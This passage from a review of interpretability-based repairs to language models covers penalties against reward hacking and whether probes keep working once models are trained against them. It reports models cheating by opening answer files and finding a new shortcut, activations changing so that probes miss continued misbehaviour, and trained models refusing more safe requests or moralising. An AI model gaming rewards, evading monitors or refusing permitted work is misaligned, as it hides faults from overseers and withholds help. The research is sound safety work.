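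Under the ordinary reward, the share of attempts that opened the file rose from about 15% to 100% within ten updates. A random direction did not change this. With the cheating direction, the model almost stopped opening the file within about ten updates and eventually solved 96% to 98% of the puzzles honestly. Discarding the attempts that opened the file worked in only one of three runs.

The target was always the lowest number in the range, so the model could learn to pick that number instead of reading the file and still count as answering "honestly". The penalty removed the shortcut it was aimed at, but it did not prevent this one.

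The effect carried over to a different task, solving chess puzzles without opening a file that contained the best move. Before any training, the model opened the file in 30% of attempts and solved 26% of the puzzles honestly. After ordinary training on the number puzzle, it opened the file 99% of the time. The models trained with the penalty opened it at most 0.4% of the time and solved between 48% and 71% of the puzzles honestly. The best of these was trained with a score from a larger model, Qwen3.6-35B, so its advantage may come from a better reader rather than from how the score was used in training.

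### Whether the probe survives

Training a model against a probe can make the probe unreliable. Training lowers the probe's score, either because the model stops misbehaving or because its activations change so that it still misbehaves but the probe no longer detects it. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (Libon and colleagues, 2026) cites the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who calls training on such signals "the most forbidden technique".

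An old probe can fail because the concept has moved, disappeared or become unreadable to linear probes. Fel and colleagues propose five levels of monitoring, since "can no longer be monitored" is too vague to distinguish these cases.

| Level | Monitor tried after training | What success shows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The original probe, unchanged | The old detector still works |
| 2 | A new linear probe at the same layer | The concept is still there, perhaps along another direction |
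| 3 | A new nonlinear probe at the same layer | The concept is there, perhaps in a more complicated form |
| 4 | A probe at a different layer | The model still represents the concept somewhere |
| 5 | A different model that reads the input or output | The concept is visible from outside, which proves nothing about the trained model's activations |

The next table gives their results for the first two levels. The scores for reward hacking are accuracies, and the others measure how well the probe ranks examples. On both scales, 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. "Through the probe" means training could directly adjust the activations the probe read. In the rows marked "score as reward", the probe's score affected only which outputs the model learned to produce.

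| Experiment | Original probe before | Original probe after | New linear probe after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy, reliance penalty | 0.98 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Reward hacking, score as reward | 0.98 | 0.87–0.90 | 0.97–0.98 |
| Reward hacking, through the probe | 0.98 | 0.57 | 0.97–0.98 |
| Harmfulness, score as reward | 0.87 | 0.84–0.86 | – |
| Harmfulness, through the probe | 0.87 | 0.58–0.64 | 0.84–0.86 |

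Both sides of the argument can find support here, since the developer's old probe had stopped working but a new one could still work. To build the new probe, the developer needs labelled examples not used in training and a reason to suspect that the old one has failed.

Longer training makes the damage worse. After 400 updates through a harmfulness probe, the original probe scored 0.30, so it tended to rate harmful answers as safer than harmless ones. New linear probes still scored 0.83 to 0.87. Old probes at many other layers had also lost accuracy, so a spare probe at another layer would not have been a reliable backup.

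A new linear probe failed only in cases outside the language models. One was a very small test network, which kept using the concept even after a removed direction was frequently refitted. Fel and colleagues say it is an open question whether monitoring would work as well in the largest models and training runs.

### Two meanings of "frozen"

Libon and colleagues found that frozen probes fail and continuously updated ones work, while Fel and colleagues got their best results on harmfulness from a frozen reader. The two groups froze different things, so their findings don't contradict each other.

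Libon and colleagues retrained Mistral 7B and a version of Llama 3 8B modified to remove its tendency to refuse, both of which readily answered harmful requests. At each step, the model wrote replies, a probe scored its activations, and training pushed them towards the harmless side of the probe's boundary. A second loss term kept the model's behaviour on ordinary requests close to the original.

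The researchers' frozen probe has fixed weights but reads the activations of the model in training. The activations soon moved to the harmless side of the probe's boundary, and the probe's loss fell to zero. But the replies still scored above 0.40 for harmfulness, on a scale from 0 (harmless) to 1 (as harmful as possible). When the researchers updated the probe after every training step, it followed the changing activations, and the replies became much less harmful.

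Fel and colleagues froze a copy of the entire initial model. They ran the trained model's text through this copy and computed the reward from a fixed direction in the copy's activations. Changes to the trained model's own activations affect this reward only if they change the text, so training can't raise the reward by changing the activations alone, as it did with the frozen probe.

They compared the methods on the same two models, and the table shows the results for Mistral. The second column shows the results when an attacker had written the opening words of a compliant reply. Utility is the average score on three general benchmarks, relative to the original model's. DPO is a form of preference training, and RAFT trains the model on its own best-ranked replies.

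| Method | Harmfulness | Harmfulness under attack | Safe requests answered | Utility | Original probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.70 | 0.77 | 91% | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| DPO | 0.25 | 0.62 | 91% | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| RAFT | 0.27 | 0.75 | 86% | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Updated probe, training through it | 0.16 | 0.22 | 91% | 0.97 | 0.64 |
| Updated direction on the current model, as reward | 0.01 | 0.07 | 72% | 0.98 | 0.84 |
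| Direction on a frozen copy, as reward | 0.01 | 0.02 | 67% | 0.98 | 0.84 |

The last two rows are almost the same, although one reader is frozen and the other is updated after every step, so freezing the copy explains little of the improvement. Both use the score as a reward for text. Fel and colleagues tested this by starting from a loss computed on the frozen copy and adding a penalty that went through a probe on the trained model. On Mistral, the original probe's score fell from 0.82 to 0.67.

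On requests that Fel and colleagues had not used to choose the checkpoint, the model trained with the frozen copy left a third of the safe ones unanswered, compared with 9% for the original. On Llama, the rate rose from 11% to 19%. Fel and colleagues describe this as a few more refusals, which understates the increase. Someone who needs a helpful assistant might reasonably prefer the updated probe, or even DPO.

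The comparison also favours Goodfire's method somewhat. Fel and colleagues tried three settings for their own reward but only one for the rival method, and ran each once. They used a single probe for the rival method, although Libon and colleagues got lower harmfulness with a set of 16 nonlinear probes. The gap between 0.16 and 0.01 is probably too large for these differences to explain fully.

Libon and colleagues saw different side effects. Their models rarely refused outright. When asked how to make a bomb, the Llama model gave a recipe for chicken fajitas, explaining that a "bomb" can be a delicious dish. Many other replies, especially from Mistral, were broken text. A probe can push a model away from harmful answers without specifying what a good answer looks like.

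Their honesty experiment worked better. The researchers trained Qwen3-14B, a model that reasons before answering, against probes for deception, then tested how often it contradicted its own stated beliefs under pressure. The honesty score rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe, with no loss of utility. The replies remained coherent and challenged false claims directly.

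Libon and colleagues conclude that the method preserves monitoring, because new linear probes scored 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness and 0.98 to 0.99 for dishonesty after training, which is success at level 2. Goodfire repeated the harmfulness experiment and also found success at level 2, but failure at level 1. A developer who reads only the paper's title might keep using the old probe.

A frozen copy protects the detector better, but it can't guarantee good answers. When Fel and colleagues trained against it for longer, the models began producing long moralising passages and repeated refusals, which the copy rated as harmless.

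## Judging whether the repair worked

A good score on the quantity that guided a repair is weak evidence that the model improved. The frozen copy, for example, gave good scores to moralising replies. A few separate checks provide stronger evidence, but most published repairs pass only some of them.

### Six checks

1. A measure of the fault that does not use the repaired unit. If a developer ablates a "flattery" feature, the feature reads zero whatever the model goes on to write. People or a separate program should judge the output, preferably not the program that supplied the labels for finding the unit.
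2. Held-out prompts. The developer picked the unit and its strength because they worked on certain prompts, so results on those prompts will look too good. Orgad and colleagues also ask whether the effect holds across random seeds and changes of setting.
3. A matched random unit. It should sit in the same layer, be active about as often and change the activations by the same amount. A convincing label can't replace this control. When Korznikov and colleagues scored how well labels fitted their features, partly random autoencoders got 0.87 and fully trained ones 0.90.
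4. Damage to other abilities, especially those closest to the fault. A model that no longer flatters may start contradicting people who are right.
5. A simpler method at equal cost. Cost includes labelled examples, computing time and attempts at tuning. If the repair gets the best of 20 strengths, a rival prompt should get the best of 20 wordings.
6. A fresh audit afterwards. Somebody who doesn't know which unit the developer changed looks again for the old fault and for new ones, with newly fitted probes, since the old ones may have stopped working.

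Auditing the model again matters even when the fault no longer appears in its output. *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found that an image model can stop producing a concept and still respond to it internally, although the response was limited for most artistic styles and copyrighted concepts. Until someone has checked the model's internals, it is safer to describe a concept as suppressed than as removed.

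### An invented comparison

Suppose a chat model often accepts false claims from its users. A developer ablates a feature labelled "flattery" and tests the repaired model on 200 held-out false claims and 200 true ones. For comparison, the developer tests the unrepaired model, the model with a random feature ablated instead, and the unrepaired model with an instruction to correct users' mistakes. Raters who don't know which version wrote a reply decide whether it accepts the claim.

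| Version | False claims accepted | True claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Unrepaired | 30% | 95% |
| Random feature ablated | 27% | 94% |
| "Flattery" feature ablated | 12% | 88% |
| Instruction added | 13% | 93% |

Accepting a false claim is the fault, so 12% of the outputs are faulty after the repair and 27% after the random control. The difference is 15 percentage points. With *n* outputs in each arm, its 95% interval is

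(*p*₁ − *p*₂) ± 1.96 √( *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n* ),

which gives 0.15 ± 0.076, or about 7 to 23 points. Chance is an unlikely explanation for a gap of that size, but the true effect could be half or one and a half times as large as the measured one.

The formula treats the two arms as unrelated, although both versions answered the same claims. A paired calculation uses only the claims on which they differ. Say 18 claims fool both versions, 6 fool only the repaired one and 36 fool only the control. The difference is still 30 out of 200, but the margin is now

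1.96 × √(6 + 36 − 30²/200) / 200 = 0.060,

so the interval narrows to between 9 and 21 points.

Neither interval accounts for the choice of control feature. If all 200 control replies come from ablating one random feature, ablating another might have given 20% instead of 27%. It would be better to ablate 20 random features in turn and report how much the results vary.

The repaired model also accepts 6 points fewer true claims than the control, with an interval from about 0 to 12, so the ablation has probably made it somewhat contrary. On false claims, the instruction does 1 point worse than the ablation, but the interval runs from roughly −5 to 7, so 200 outputs are too few to tell which is better. The instruction also seems to reduce acceptance of true claims less. The developer has good evidence that the feature influences the fault, but should probably still use the instruction.

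### Steering against prompting

Comparisons with real models have often had the same result. In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested many methods for detecting concepts in Gemma 2 language models and for steering the models towards them. The benchmark starts from 500 concepts. In the steering test, the model answers ordinary instructions while a method tries to steer it towards a concept. Another language model then gives each answer a score of 0, 1 or 2 on each of three criteria: whether it includes the concept, whether it follows the instruction and whether it is fluent.

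The final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 3 / (1/2 + 1/2 + 1/1) = 1.5, and a single 0 makes the final score 0. A fluent answer that ignores the concept therefore scores 0, as does gibberish about the concept.

| Method | Steering score (0–2) |
|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 |
| LoRA, which fine-tunes a small addition to the weights | 0.615 |
| Difference of means | 0.239 |
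| Sparse autoencoder | 0.165 |

In AxBench's detection test, the difference of means scored 0.942 and the sparse autoencoder 0.695, where random guessing would score 0.5. The difference of means detected concepts very well but steered the model poorly. AxBench's steering results are almost as strong evidence against plain directions as against sparse autoencoders, though the paper is often cited as evidence against the autoencoders.

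Some researchers find the comparison with prompting unfair because developers train chat models to follow instructions. That training explains why prompting works better, but a developer still has no reason to choose the weaker method. The objection is stronger when a prompt can't do the job, for instance when a model has learned to conceal a behaviour or an image generator takes no prompt.

Several groups replied that the benchmark had steered with the wrong features. Researchers usually pick a feature by the texts that activate it. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argue that these texts are a poor guide to how well the feature steers, and that its influence on the output is a better one. They report that choosing features by their influence closes most of the gap to the simple methods. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*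 (2026) also finds that picking the features with the highest statistical scores works poorly, and suggests including related features into which a concept has split.

The most detailed reply is *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026). They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their own questions with topics such as "baseball", and matched each feature with the tag it predicted best. They dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts, dropped features with little influence on the output, and kept the 50 best matches. On several forums, steering Gemma 2 with these features scored about as well as LoRA had in the original benchmark, but prompting still scored higher.

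This is progress, but the comparison with LoRA is weaker than it looks. Jørgensen and Hansen took the LoRA score from the original benchmark and did not train LoRA on their own concepts. Prompting did better with the new, simpler labels, so LoRA might have improved too. Jørgensen and Hansen also started with features and kept those that had a good tag, whereas a developer starts with a fault and needs a feature for it, which may not exist.

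Steering also took more attempts than prompting. For every feature they tried 20 strengths on 20 instructions, producing 400 texts, while each prompt got a single attempt. They chose the strength on some instructions and scored it on others, so the search didn't inflate the result, but anyone who uses steering still has to run it. *Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) tries to shorten the search by predicting from the autoencoder's weights alone which features will need strong steering. Its predictions had a rank correlation of up to about 0.55 in absolute value with the steering strength actually needed. On one of the paper's models, the method could predict only whether a feature would respond at all.

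The two replies to AxBench also disagree about how to choose units. Arad and colleagues put most weight on a feature's influence on the output, but when Jørgensen and Hansen left that criterion out, performance fell only a little. Their results may be due mostly to careful labels.

The automatic judge adds some uncertainty, because Jørgensen and Hansen found that it gave a 0 to some texts that clearly contained the concept. A small trial with Danish students gave no clear sign that the judge favours one method over another. The 2026 results thus weaken AxBench's conclusion about autoencoders versus fine-tuning, but not its conclusion about prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as controlled damage to the model, more useful for research than in a product.

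### Detecting harmful requests

Weak steering doesn't matter for a monitor, which doesn't have to change the model. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether autoencoder features help detect harmful intent in requests to a Gemma 2 chat model. They expected a classifier that uses a few meaningful features to work better on unfamiliar prompts, because it would have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns.

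The classifiers were trained on 4,046 prompts and tested on 3,850 from other sources. Some of the harmful test prompts used kinds of jailbreaks (wording meant to get around a model's safety training) that the classifiers had not seen. Some harmless ones looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

An ordinary linear probe on the activations scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. The best single feature couldn't fit the training data. A probe on about 20 features fit it and also worked on new prompts of the familiar kind, but it was clearly worse on the unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed about half the gap.

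The problem came partly from information the autoencoder had discarded. When the researchers trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction, its score fell by only 0.002 on familiar test prompts but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. Testing only on familiar prompts would have missed most of the loss.

The features did help expose a flaw in the training data. One of them was among the best at separating harmful from harmless prompts only because it responded to question marks, and only the harmless training set contained questions. The team then cleaned the data, which also helped the linear probe, so the final scores understate the autoencoder's contribution. Still, these results and failures elsewhere led the team to give basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

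Other work mostly agrees. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni and Engels (2025) compared probes on 113 classification tasks, including versions with few examples, unbalanced classes or wrong labels. Autoencoder features performed best on some datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods brought no consistent gain. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, they report that promising results for autoencoders repeatedly disappeared once they had looked hard for a strong ordinary method.

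*Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) reports a contrary result, in which probes on each feature's highest value across the whole text beat probes on raw activations. The method helps when the evidence is scattered through a prompt. Smith and colleagues saw little benefit from it on their task, and they report that in Kantamneni and Engels's tests it did not reliably beat a more flexible probe that can also use the whole text.

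Sam Marks, one of the researchers behind SHIFT, objected that DeepMind had tested the wrong thing. He argued that the test assumes a classifier built on a few sensible concepts generalises better to new data, which might not be true even with a perfect autoencoder. He preferred to have a person remove irrelevant features, as in SHIFT. Neel Nanda of the DeepMind team replied that several failures together had changed his mind, and that a large gap on something as important as harmful intent still counts against the method.

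Marks is right that the experiment can't settle whether autoencoders find the model's real concepts, but Nanda's answer is more relevant to a developer choosing a monitor.

Marks has since acknowledged that a simpler method than SHIFT, deleting gendered words from the biographies, also does well at telling professors from nurses, so the test was easier than it had seemed. He still thinks feature removal could help where nobody can isolate the unwanted concept with a word list or labelled data. That is plausible, but it needs testing on a task where deleting words fails.

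### Discovering a fault and acting on it

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, attribute the mixed record to a difference in tasks. Autoencoders failed when researchers wanted to detect or steer with a concept they had already named, and succeeded when researchers wanted to discover unknown concepts. For example, a researcher might ask which properties of a headline attract readers and get a list of candidate features. On that kind of task, autoencoders produced more statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model or counting words and phrases, and raters found those hypotheses more helpful.

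Their argument also explains why imperfect features do less harm in a search than in a monitor, which fails if it misses half the harmful requests. If a feature suggests that headlines about surprises attract readers, a researcher can check by labeling the headlines for surprise directly. The feature is then no longer needed, so it doesn't matter if it missed half the examples.

An earlier title of the paper advised against using autoencoders to act on known concepts. Peng and colleagues dropped that advice in the 2026 version and now say results on known concepts are improving.

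Most of the evidence fits the view that autoencoders are better suited to open searches than to steering, but simpler methods can also work for open searches, and autoencoders aren't always the best tool for them. Kantamneni and Engels found spurious links in datasets without using an autoencoder. According to Smith and colleagues, they did it by reading the texts on which an ordinary probe scored highest. In AuditBench, using autoencoder features for discovery added little to plain conversation with the model.

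Developers can reasonably use one method to find a fault and another to fix it. Wang and colleagues, for example, used an autoencoder to explain emergent misalignment but reversed most of it with ordinary fine-tuning.

### How the main repairs score

The table shows grades for ten repairs on the six checks. "Yes" means the repair did well, "partly" means the result was mixed or the test was weak, and "no" means the repair did badly. A dash means there is no result to grade.

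Some grades are based on a single finding. Artifact ablation gets a "no" for the fresh audit because Tousi and colleagues found defects that remained after it. DiffLens gets a "partly" against simpler methods because it beat them only very slightly on gender. CBDebug gets a "no" because average accuracy fell on CelebA. The cheating penalty did best on the other checks, but the model learned a new shortcut.

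| Repair | Measured without the unit | Held-out cases | Random control | Other abilities intact | Beats simpler methods | Fresh audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablating artifact channels | Yes | Partly | Partly | – | – | No |
| Steering against omitted objects | Yes | Yes | – | – | Partly | – |
| DiffLens, for gender | Yes | – | – | Partly | Partly | – |
| FairFlow | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | – |
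| SHIFT, on a classifier | Yes | Yes | – | – | Partly | – |
| Preventative steering with persona vectors | Yes | Yes | – | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| CBDebug, on classifiers | Yes | Yes | – | No | Partly | Partly |
| Feature rewards against invented claims | Partly | – | – | Yes | – | – |
| Reliance penalty against sycophancy | Partly | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | – |
| Cheating penalty | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | No |
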